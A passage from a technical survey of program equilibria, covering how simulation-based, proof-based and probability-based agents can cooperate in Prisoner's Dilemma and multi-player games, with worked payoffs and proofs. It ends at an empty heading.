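The second player therefore gets at most 2, not 2.4. A single simulated D could come from an opponent who cooperates 60% of the time as agreed or from one who never cooperates, and the program has to punish it in both cases.

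Some well-known repeated-game strategies also depend on more than the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches otherwise, so it depends on both players' last moves. Grim trigger defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it depends on the whole history.

A program could try to find its own last move by simulating itself as well as its opponent. But if each run starts two new ones with probability 1−ε, runs multiply faster than the random line can stop them. With ε = 0.01, each run starts 1.98 new runs on average, so the tenth level alone has about 930 runs on average. The probability z that a run and everything it starts eventually stops satisfies z = ε + (1−ε)z², and the relevant solution is ε/(1−ε), or about 1%.

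The runs are certain to stop only if ε is at least 1/2. Above 1/2, DefectBot gets more than 2 against the program, so cooperating is no longer the best reply. The program can safely start a second simulation with a probability below ε, because each run then starts fewer than one new run on average. The same problem arises when a program simulates two opponents, and coordinating the random draws can solve it in both cases.

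### Adding PrudentBot's test

A second test doesn't always cause this growth. A simulating version of PrudentBot, for example, can run X on DefectBot as well as on itself. If X is a copy, it may run DefectBot, but DefectBot returns D at once, so the second test adds only a few short runs at each level.

The DefectBot test causes a different problem. The results below are also new and unpublished. Suppose the program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs both tests, cooperating only if X cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. A copy fails the DefectBot test with probability ε, because it sometimes cooperates without simulating. The probability p that two copies cooperate therefore satisfies p = ε + (1−ε)²p, so p is only about 1/2 when ε is small. A single failure makes every run above it in the chain of simulations defect, and the chain is long enough that a failure is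 likely.

Repeating the DefectBot test mostly solves this. If the program runs the test twice and accepts X when X defects at least once, a copy fails the test with probability ε². With ε = 0.01, two copies cooperate about 99% of the time and get about 1.99 each. Against CooperateBot, which never defects, the program gets 2.99. So simulation can closely imitate PrudentBot, as long as the second test uses a program as simple as DefectBot.

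Filan would prefer to test whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected, but he didn't see how to do this by simulation. Running the opponent on DefectBot only shows how it treats a different program, and running it on the program's own code doesn't make that program defect. Oesterheld mentioned cruder checks, such as defecting if the opponent never reads the other program's code. He thought these would help in a tournament but found them unsatisfying.

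### The cost of a small ε

When two copies play, each player's program starts (1−ε)/ε nested simulations on average. A smaller ε loses less to DefectBot but takes longer:

| ε | Average number of nested simulations | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

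The number of runs varies a lot between matches. With ε = 0.01, a player's computation ends within 69 runs about half the time, but takes more than 500 runs about 0.7% of the time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, which gives a version of the program in a few lines of Python, also notes that it can take a long time to run. Filan took part in a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long.

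A time limit like Howard's, after which the program defects, can protect it. With the random line, copies rarely reach the limit. If ε is 0.01 and the limit allows 1,000 runs, a player reaches it in about one match in 23,000. A DefectBot written to waste time gains nothing, because the program defects when time runs out.

Filan found the long exchange of simulations wasteful, since two proof-based FairBots only need to find one proof, whose length has nothing to do with ε. Oesterheld agreed, especially for very small values of ε, but replied that a compiler could shorten the computation. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a computer and often removes unnecessary steps. It could look at the two programs and see that they will call each other until one makes its opening move. It would then

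1. draw the number of nested calls at random, with the right probabilities, without making the calls;
2. take the opening move of whichever program would have stopped there;
3. apply both programs' response rules to that move in turn, as many times as necessary.

For two ε-grounded FairBots, the opening move is C and the response rule is to copy, so the compiler could return C immediately. Oesterheld had in mind a compiler that recognises this particular pattern and simplifies it, as existing compilers do with other patterns, rather than one that runs a general search for proofs.

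His reply is convincing for opponents that the compiler recognises. A compiler might miss the pattern in an unusually written program, and then the full chain of simulations would have to run. Unlike CliqueBot, the program would still cooperate, but more slowly. Filan suggested a broader combination, in which a program first looks for a proof that the good outcome happens and simulates only if it finds none.

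Even without a compiler, the computation needed for simulation is easier to estimate than that needed for a proof search. A programmer who chooses ε knows the average number of runs against a copy and the most that DefectBot can gain. For proof-based FairBots, how long the proofs must be is still an open problem, as Levine notes.

Simulation also works on programs that are hard to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which is straightforward to run even though its output may be difficult or impossible to predict by proof. They also suggest that the "programs" could be prompts that people write for language models. An ε-grounded FairBot could play against such a model by giving it the same input it will receive in the match and copying its answer, without needing to know how the model arrived at it.

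## Simulation with shared randomness and with more than two players

A program that responds to a single simulated move can't support every outcome that programs can reach by comparing code. It also fails with three or more players, because it would have to simulate several opponents at once. Cooper and colleagues worked on both problems and measured their results against Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which covers any number of players.

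### The standard set by comparing code

Tennenholtz's programs play an agreed strategy if all their texts match, and punish otherwise. With n players, the program must also list, for each player i, the strategies the others use to punish i if only i's text differs.

The punishment holds player i to the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on i by randomising independently when i replies as well as possible. The theorem is that these programs can support any feasible payoffs (those the players can reach by randomising independently) that give every player at least their minimax payoff.

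Tennenholtz adds that no other payoffs are possible. Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together. Each gets 2 at their own favourite place, 1 at the other's favourite and 0 if they go to different places. If they could choose the place with a shared coin toss, each would get 1.5 on average. But if they randomise independently, they sometimes go to different places, so 1.5 each isn't feasible in Tennenholtz's sense.

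The folk theorem for repeated games does include such averages, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) explains. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* also obtains them in a one-shot program game by making payoffs shrink as programs use more computing time.

### Three players

With three players, an ε-grounded program that simulates both opponents starts two new runs with probability 1−ε. We met the same growth when a program simulated itself and one opponent. With n players, each run starts (n−1)(1−ε) new runs on average. If this number is above 1, there is a positive probability that the computation never ends. If it is exactly 1, the computation ends but takes infinitely long on average. For a finite average, we need

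ε > (n−2)/(n−1).

The threshold for ε is 1/2 for three players, 2/3 for four and 9/10 for eleven. A program with such a large ε mostly acts without simulating anyone. Starting a random number of simulations doesn't help, because the runs can go on forever whenever the average number started is above 1, as Cooper and colleagues show.

Sometimes one simulation is enough. In their three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including herself, and each defector keeps 2. A program can simulate one of the other two players at random and copy the result. If player 1 defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability p, where

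p = (1−ε)q/2 + (1−ε)p/2, so p = q(1−ε)/(1+ε).

By defecting, player 1 gains q and loses 2p, so defecting doesn't benefit player 1 if ε ≤ 1/3. Nobody needs to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

Another of their games does require this knowledge. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 is a referee who can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and the referee does nothing, everyone gets 6.

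A player who defects gains 5. Retaliation by the other player and a fine from the referee each reduce the defector's payoff by 3, so it takes both to deter defection. But if the referee simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may just be punishing player 2. Cooper and colleagues show that the referee can't solve this problem by choosing at random whom to simulate.

### Reading the same random numbers

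Their solution gives every program the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program has a strategy π for a repeated game and does the following:

1. Count the entries before the first one below ε. Call this number T.
2. If T is 0, make π's opening move.
3. Otherwise, run all n programs, including itself, on the sequence with its first T entries removed. Repeat this with T−1 entries removed, and so on down to one. Record the results as rounds 1 to T.
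4. Respond to this record as π would.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Then T is 3, and the program runs everyone on the sequences that start at 0.35, 0.81 and 0.04. The runs that start at 0.81 have T = 1, so they run everyone on the sequence that starts at 0.04. Those runs have T = 0 and stop immediately. Every branch of the tree therefore ends at the same entry, 0.04, however many players there are.

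A program can't detect which entries its caller removed, so it can't determine whether it is being simulated. Similarly, a player in a repeated game that may end at any time doesn't know whether the current round is the last.

With three players and T = 10, the tree still has more than a million runs, but most are repeats. If the computer stores the results, each program runs at most once on each shortened sequence, which leaves 30 simulations. With ε = 0.01, three players need about 300 simulations on average.

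Suppose all players but one submit such programs with the same ε. Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's expected payoff is ε times their total payoff in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. This holds whatever the remaining player submits, as long as the programs halt. They derive a folk theorem from this result. For small enough ε, the programs can support any payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that require a shared coin. The two friends can therefore get 1.5 each.

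This range is wider than Tennenholtz's, except for payoffs that leave some player with exactly the minimax. But the programs must have more in common than FairBots do. If they use different values of ε, they still halt, but the match no longer corresponds to a repeated game. Oesterheld notes that if they read different public sequences, it is as if they had no shared randomness.

If a simulated program reads private random numbers, the simulator records a special symbol instead of the program's move, and the strategy π can punish this. The simulator checks only whether the program reads the numbers, because no general method can determine whether they affect its move. But a player may have a good reason to use private numbers, such as choosing a password, an example Oesterheld gave Filan. If players have to use the shared numbers, everyone can predict the password, and only the threat of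 punishment stops the other players from using it.

The programs could generate the shared sequence without a third party. Each designer could write some random bits into their program, and the programs could combine everyone's bits into a seed for the sequence. No designer could bias the result if the others chose their bits at random. But a finite seed allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a greatest possible T. A program running at that T can rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that finding the greatest T would take too much computation if the seed is long enough.

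### Without shared randomness

Suppose instead that each program has its own random sequence. Each program can still use the same algorithm, passing its own numbers to every program it simulates. All its simulations still end together and form a consistent repeated game, but each player's program simulates a different game. Player 3 may defect in one program's simulation and cooperate in another's, and neither result determines what she does in the real match.

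This doesn't matter in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's move. The average payoffs in these games depend only on how often each player makes each move, not on which moves occur together. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games, their programs can support all feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

In the referee game, for example, if player 2 defects with probability q, the referee and player 3 each see a defection with probability at least q(1−ε). Player 2 gains at most 5q − 6q(1−ε), which isn't positive if ε ≤ 1/6.

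The Prisoner's Dilemma is another, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2. The theorem therefore covers the outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, which a program that looks at only one simulated move can't support. With a longer record, the players can agree on a pattern such as C, C, C, D, D, and a D in the wrong round reveals a cheater. So for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, simulation matches Tennenholtz's range, except perhaps where a player gets exactly 1.

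In other games, a cheater can exploit the fact that the real match uses different random numbers. Even a long record may not expose her if she defects only occasionally, because her program can read the entry just after the first one below ε and defect only if that entry is less than q. All the runs within one player's simulation contain this entry, so she defects in all of them or in none. Each opponent therefore catches her with probability at most q, independently of the others and of what she does in the match.

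Cooper and colleagues use this to characterise which payoffs the programs can support. Suppose player i switches from the agreed strategy to another one with probability q, and each opponent independently sees this with probability q. The agreed payoffs are possible only if the opponents have responses that make every such switch unprofitable for every q. A slightly stricter condition is sufficient.

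A trust game shows what this excludes. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep everything, or be fair and return $4.

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Tennenholtz's programs can support the payoffs 4 and 2. But suppose player 2 is greedy with probability q. Player 1 sees greedy play with probability q and keeps the money, so player 2 gets (1−q)(2+4q) on average. At q = 1/4 that is 2.25, which is more than the 2 player 2 would get by never being greedy.

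A different pair of simulating programs fixes this. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair, and player 1's program runs it twice with independent random numbers, sending the money only if it is fair both times. The runs end because player 2's program runs no simulations itself. A player 2 who is greedy with probability q now gets (1−q)²(2+4q), which is never more than 2.

### An outcome that no simulating programs can reach

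Cooper and colleagues define a *simulationist* program to find the limits of simulation in general. Such a program uses the submitted programs only by running them, and only against opponents that are themselves submitted programs or simulationist programs.

Without the condition on opponents, a program could run an ε-grounded FairBot against a CliqueBot-like program that compares texts. The FairBot would usually copy that program's move, which would reveal something about the FairBot's own text.

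Now consider three pirates with 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by running off with the gold, or hire a lawyer. The payoffs are as follows:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, or a lone defector gets 14. The others get 0.
- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.
- If one hires a lawyer and the other two cooperate, the one with the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

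Two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so a payoff of 10 each is within the range covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Simulation-based programs can also achieve this payoff with shared randomness, but not without it.

The proof gives each program i a time step Tᵢ, the depth of its tree of simulations in a given match. The players' time steps are independent. A program can detect a deviation only if it occurs at an earlier time step than the program's own. We also assume that no program avoids punishment by refusing to halt.

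1. Let t be the largest number such that T₁ is at least t with probability 3/4 or more. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever T₁ ≥ t, and call the probability of this a.
2. The others can't deter her by defecting. Even if they always did, she would get at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5.
3. They therefore have to hire lawyers. Let b be the probability that T₂ ≥ t+1, which pirate 2 needs in order to detect the defection. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 gains 4a(1−b) − b. This is positive unless b is at least 3/4.
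4. Now let pirate 2 defect whenever T₂ ≥ t+1. By the same argument, T₁ must be at least t+2 with probability 3/4 or more.
5. But t was the largest number with this property for pirate 1, so the agreement isn't an equilibrium.

The punishment works only if both pirates hire lawyers in the same match, and they can't coordinate this reliably enough without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can reach, even for two players.

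### Watching a simulation of one's own game

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the players a shared device that simulates their match and shows them the result before they move. A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who see its result know that they are in the real match and that their moves can't influence each other, so they defect. The simulated players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

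The device therefore also shows simulations to the simulated players, and so on. Each time, there is a small probability, say 1%, that it runs no simulation, and the players at that level move without seeing anything. Players at every other level see all the moves made below them but can't tell whether players at a higher level see theirs.

This is equivalent to a repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round and the real match is the last, so the usual folk theorem applies. For example, both players can use grim trigger. With our payoffs, a player who defects gains 1 if this is the real match, which has a probability of 1%. Otherwise, the players at every level above defect too, and the player gets 1 instead of 2 in the real match, so defecting lowers the player's expected payoff.

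Kovarik and colleagues work out what a player should believe when it wonders whether it is being simulated, and show that the equivalence also holds from that player's point of view. But they point out that grim trigger can also enforce unfair agreements. For example, one player could demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness as roughly a decentralised version of this device. The programs run the simulations themselves but need a common source of random numbers, whereas the device works only if both players trust it and can't distinguish its simulations from reality.

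### When simulation costs money

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice decides whether to let a company, Bobble, use its AI to invest her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. Without simulation, Bobble usually defects in equilibrium, so Alice walks away.

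Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to find out what the AI will do. She can still walk away as before, but there is also a better equilibrium:

- Bobble defects 7% of the time. Simulating then saves Alice an average of 7% of $100,000, which is exactly its cost, so she doesn't mind whether she simulates.
- Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. If Bobble defects, it gets $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is the same as it gets by cooperating.

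Alice gains $16,250 on average, and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. This is because Bobble's rate of defection determines whether simulation is worth the cost to Alice. By the same arithmetic, this equilibrium disappears if simulation costs more than $20,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in a broad class of trust games. It can also harm both, for instance when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. In zero-sum games, only the simulator can benefit.

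Their model assumes that the simulator always makes the best reply to what she learns. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is to defect whatever the opponent does, so the information is worthless to her and she would not give up any payoff to get it. ε-grounded FairBot gets cooperation from its opponent because its code commits it to returning C after seeing C.

### What proof-based programs can do in these games

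Proof-based programs can reach the pirates' agreement. The following argument is new and unpublished. Let each pirate's program cooperate if PA proves that both of the others cooperate, and hire a lawyer otherwise. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the statements that pirates 1, 2 and 3, respectively, cooperate.

1. PA ⊢ □(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃) → A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃, because a proof that all three cooperate contains what each program is looking for.
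2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that all three cooperate, so they do, and each gets 10.
3. Suppose pirate 1 submits another program. If it doesn't cooperate with certainty, a sound PA has no proof that it does. Both of the others then hire lawyers, and she gets 9.
4. If her program does cooperate with certainty, she gets at most 10, so she can't gain by switching.

One proof can cover all the players, so adding more doesn't multiply the searches. Pirates 2 and 3 search for a proof of the same fact about pirate 1 in the same system, so they can't disagree about her as two simulations can, and they punish her together. If proofs have a length limit, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem gives the same result when the limit is large enough.

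This works for the pirates because the punishment is the same whoever is to blame. In the referee game, a similar rule would make player 3 defect whenever she can't prove that player 2 cooperates. If player 2 then defected, the referee might find no proof that either of them cooperates and wouldn't know whom to fine. A more elaborate rule might identify the culprit.

Nobody has published a characterisation for proof-based programs comparable to the one for simulation. Critch's cooperation theorem covers two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Duclaux and colleagues restrict their framework to two-player games in which both players have the same actions. Oesterheld told Filan he was fairly sure that proof-based programs with shared randomness could achieve a full folk theorem, probably by borrowing from the ε-grounded programs, but nobody has published a proof.

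## Agents that hold probabilities about each other's choices

Dai's formula for UDT uses probabilities. An agent that can assign probabilities to its opponent's moves doesn't need to prove anything about the opponent or simulate it. But the opponent may also be estimating the agent's move, and the two estimates have to be consistent with the moves they lead to.

### An oracle for programs that call the oracle

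A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict programs that call the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle O that can. It takes a number p between 0 and 1 and a program M, which may toss coins and call O itself. If M is certain to stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
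- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random.

The last rule avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks O whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to return 1, then returns 0 if O answers 1 (yes) and returns 1 if O answers 0 (no). If O always answered 1, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if O answers 1 half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is acceptable.

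Any table of oracle answers determines how often each program returns 1 when it uses that table, and therefore which answers are wrong. Correcting those answers changes how the programs behave, so the new table may be wrong as well. A reflective oracle is a table that needs no correction. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that one exists. The theorem applies because O can answer 1 with any probability when M returns 1 with probability exactly p, so O's answers don't have to jump from 0 to 1.

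### Why payoff maximisers defect

An agent can use O to maximise its payoff as follows:

1. It writes down a program E that plays the match twice, once with the agent's move set to D and once with it set to C. The opponent's program runs normally both times.
2. E returns 1 with probability (u_D − u_C + 1)/2, where u_D and u_C are the agent's payoffs in the two runs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
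3. The agent asks O whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It defects if the answer is 1 and cooperates if it is 0.

We rescale our payoffs by dividing them by 3. Defecting then gives 1/3 more on average, whatever the opponent does, so E returns 1 with probability 2/3. O must therefore return 1, and the agent defects. An opponent of the same design also defects, even if it is an exact copy. The agents avoid a regress because each calls the oracle only once and never runs E.

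Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of such agents, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when O answers their questions correctly, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. The researchers offer their result as a foundation for classical game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

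These agents defect because they use causal decision theory. E changes the agent's move but not the answers the opponent gets when it asks O about the agent. If the opponent copies the agent's probability of cooperating, the agent still defects and both get 1, while CooperateBot would get 2 against the same opponent.

An agent could instead change O's answer to the agent's own query wherever any program makes that query. It would then cooperate with an exact copy, which makes the same query. This is the substitution method again, so it doesn't cover a copy with renamed variables, which queries O about a different program. The altered oracle may also give wrong answers about other programs.

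### Two copying programs

We can use O to rewrite M, the program that runs its opponent and copies the result, so that it cooperates with exactly the same probability as its opponent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can do this without running the opponent. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, and narrows down the opponent's probability by querying O on whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It stops once the digits and answers settle which number is larger, and cooperates if the opponent's probability is the larger one.

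If two of these programs cooperate with probabilities p and q, the only condition is p = q. Every value is possible:

1. Choose any x between 0 and 1, and let O answer questions about the two programs as if each cooperated with probability x.
2. Each program copies the other's apparent probability, so each really does cooperate with probability x, and O's answers are correct.
3. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that we can fix some of an oracle's answers in advance and still find correct answers to all the other questions. So a reflective oracle exists for every x.

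Each program gets 1 + x, which can be anything from 1 to 2. The regress is gone, but the oracle determines the outcome, not the programs. A small chance of cooperating without querying the oracle would force p = q = 1, as it does for ε-grounded FairBot.

The original existence proof gives no way to compute a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues work with one that is limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to it, but without a bound on the remaining error. They use it to model players who are uncertain about each other's strategies and learn over a long game. Their class of strategies includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about that class. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

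This doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because constant defection is also an equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Wyeth and colleagues discuss an example in which each strategy cooperates until some date, and defects forever after that date or after any earlier defection. A player who expects the opponent to stop cooperating in round 10 may do best to stop just before, so how long cooperation lasts depends on the players' initial beliefs. All players must also use the same oracle, which in effect determines their equilibrium.

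### Conditioning or intervening

UDT evaluates an action by supposing that the agent's algorithm returns it. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics can treat this supposition in two ways. It can *condition* on "my algorithm returns C", treating it as evidence about everything else, including the opponent. Or it can *intervene*, setting the algorithm's output to C and changing only what depends on that output.

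Both methods lead to cooperation with an exact copy. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that they give different results when the agents are merely similar. FDT is functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Yudkowsky and Soares. The argument goes as follows:

1. Real agents have limited computing power, so they can only approximate the ideal theory.
2. Two agents will approximate it in different ways, so they run different algorithms.
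3. Setting the output of one algorithm doesn't change the output of the other. An agent that intervenes on its own output therefore treats the opponent's move as fixed, and defects.
4. Both algorithms try to do what the ideal theory recommends, so the output of one is evidence about the output of the other. An agent that conditions will cooperate if this evidence is strong enough.

We can work out how strong it has to be. Suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend C or D, and that each player independently follows the recommendation with probability r. These are the agent's expected payoffs, from a new, unpublished calculation:

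| r | Conditioning on C | Conditioning on D | Intervening with C | Intervening with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 1.36 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The conditioning agent cooperates only if r is above about 0.85. (In the last row, the intervening agent still assumes that the two algorithms are different. If it knew that they were the same, it would cooperate.)

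The calculation also exposes a weakness in conditioning. The agent's move is evidence about the opponent only because it is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose r is 0.9 and the agent is already 99% sure that the theory recommends cooperation. Its own move then barely changes its estimate of what the opponent will do. It expects 1.80 from cooperating and 2.67 from defecting, so it defects. With this r, it cooperates only if its initial probability that the theory recommends cooperation is between about 17% and 83%. The post requires that nothing "screens off" the correlation in this way, but an agent that has thought hard about the Prisoner's Dilemma may well violate that condition.

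### Replies to the argument

With our payoffs, an intervening agent should cooperate if the probability that its opponent runs the same algorithm is above 1/2. According to the post, this probability is far lower, because a theory can be approximated in so many ways and even the smallest difference makes two algorithms distinct.

Another reply is that the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy, so both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly there and approximate it only in harder cases. The author answers that the agents would have to divide easy cases from hard ones in exactly the same way. This answer is plausible for messy real situations, where it is unclear what counts as the same problem, but weaker for a program game with a fixed payoff table, where two agents only have to agree about one case.

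The agents could also try to reason as if they were the ideal theory, since both approximations depend on it. The author thinks this fails too, because each agent would imagine that it is the ideal theory and that its opponent is an imitator who will cooperate regardless, so both would defect.

A commenter objected that the argument takes diagrams of algorithms too seriously. On this view, an agent draws such a diagram because it is a useful model of what happens when the agent decides, so different agents can draw different ones. An agent could therefore represent two similar algorithms by a single node. That would restore cooperation, but the agent would need a rule for when two algorithms are similar enough to share a node. Soares and Fallenstein had already noted that nobody knows how to construct these diagrams in general.

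Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises a more basic problem with intervening. If an algorithm returns D, then "it returns C" is mathematically false, and there is no good model of what would follow from it. In ordinary mathematics, a false assumption implies everything. We could block that by letting the agent suppose the false statement while staying certain of the axioms that refute it, but then its beliefs would no longer obey the laws of probability.

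Schwarz also suggests that a simpler way to build agents that cooperate with their twins is to make them care about each other. If each player in our game values both payoffs equally, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3, and against a defector, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. An ordinary causal agent will then cooperate, though this changes the payoffs instead of solving the original game.

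Conditioning avoids Schwarz's problem as long as the agent assigns some probability to each of its possible outputs, but it has its own difficulties. The FDT post acknowledges a decision problem, Troll Bridge, in which people usually think intervening gives the right answer. It also acknowledges that two conditioning agents may fail to cooperate if they started from different principles and developed separately, because their choices might be only weakly correlated.

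### What logical induction does and doesn't prove

A conditioning agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm that provides them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

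Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these prices converge and that their limits obey the laws of probability. The algorithm can also recognise patterns before it finds proofs. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the prices of successive theorems approach 1, even if their proofs are too long to find in time.

None of these theorems shows that two agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They describe long-run behavior, so they guarantee nothing about a single match. They also put few constraints on the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. The probability that the opponent cooperates *given* that the agent cooperates is a ratio of two prices. If the agent always defects, both prices approach 0, and the theorems don't determine the ratio. Much as with a spurious proof, the agent could go on believing that cooperation would give it a payoff of 0 and never find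 out otherwise.

The usual remedy is for agents to try each action occasionally, but the result then depends on how they experiment. Suppose an agent plays a long series of matches against its copy, and both defect except when they experiment by cooperating, with a small probability ε.

- If they experiment independently, the opponent cooperates with probability ε whatever the agent does. Cooperating gives 2ε on average and defecting gives 1 + 2ε, so the agent learns to keep defecting.
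- If they always experiment in the same matches, the agent gets 2 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects. It learns to cooperate.

Slepnev's objection to random actions in the 2011 model applies here too: the copies would have to make the same random choices.

The proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't work for these agents either, because Löb's theorem fails when we replace proof with probable belief. Suppose two agents each cooperate if they are more than 90% sure that the other will. They may both be sure that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate, or both be sure that the other will defect, and so defect. Both outcomes are consistent, as they were for the two copying programs.

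### Payor's lemma

James Payor's lemma avoids some of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. It was the basis for the shorter proof that two FairBots cooperate, but it is more general. Let □ be any operator on sentences that follows two rules:

- Rule 1: If ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x.
- Rule 2: If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ □x → □y.

Payor's lemma states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof is the same as the one for two FairBots, with x in place of φ. It uses rule 2 once, to get from x → (□x → x) to □x → □(□x → x), and rule 1 once, to get from □x → x to □(□x → x).

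Critch used the lemma to design a rule for groups. Let E be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Each agent cooperates if its own formal system proves that if all the agents' systems prove E, then E is true. The systems can differ, as long as each contains PA. Let □ mean "all the agents' systems prove". The agents' rules together imply E ↔ □(□E → E). By Payor's lemma E is provable, so everyone cooperates.

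In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch calls a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it has verified that it will cooperate. His agents cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy, which is easier than verifying that everyone will cooperate. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* compared the rule to an assurance contract. People who sign one promise to fund a project only if enough others do, which is an easier decision than donating unconditionally.

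### From proof to belief

Abram Demski tried to extend the lemma to probabilities in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023). Let Bx mean "the probability of x is greater than c", where c is a fixed threshold such as 0.9. He assumes that the formal system can reason about these probabilities, and that

- if ⊢ x, then ⊢ "x has probability 1", and
- if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ "y is at least as probable as x".

B then follows both of the rules above, so Payor's lemma holds with B in place of □.

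Löb's theorem needs a stronger assumption than Payor's lemma, because its proof combines a belief in x → y with a belief in x to get a belief in y. If x → y and x each have a probability above 0.9, we can only conclude that y has a probability above 0.8. In general, the threshold falls from c to 2c − 1, and it falls further each time the proof repeats the step. Payor's lemma only needs the case where x → y is a theorem, so the threshold stays at c.

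The lemma also shows how a decision rule can prevent agents from confidently defecting against each other. Suppose each agent cooperates exactly when B(BE → E) holds, and both are sure that E is false. Then they don't believe E, so "if we believe E, then E is true" holds automatically. If they know that they don't believe E, they also believe this conditional, and the rule makes them cooperate, so E is true.

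Unfortunately, the same reasoning makes the agents exploitable. Demski considers adding the natural axiom that a sentence has probability 0 if the system refutes it. The following argument, which is not in his post, shows what happens when one of these agents plays DefectBot:

1. The system proves that DefectBot defects, so it refutes E.
2. By the new axiom, it proves that E has probability 0, and therefore that the agent doesn't believe E.
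3. It therefore proves BE → E, because the premise is false.
4. By rule 1, it proves B(BE → E). The agent cooperates and gets 0.

The proof-based version of the rule doesn't have this problem. To prove "if E is provable, then E is true" when E is false, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. An agent that uses probabilities lacks this limit on self-knowledge, so it can be certain that it doesn't trust DefectBot and cooperate for that reason.

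If we try to repair the rule by requiring the agent to believe E as well, it reduces to "cooperate if you believe that everyone will", which also permits mutual defection. The original condition becomes redundant because BE already implies B(BE → E), by rule 2 applied to E → (BE → E).

### What remains unproved

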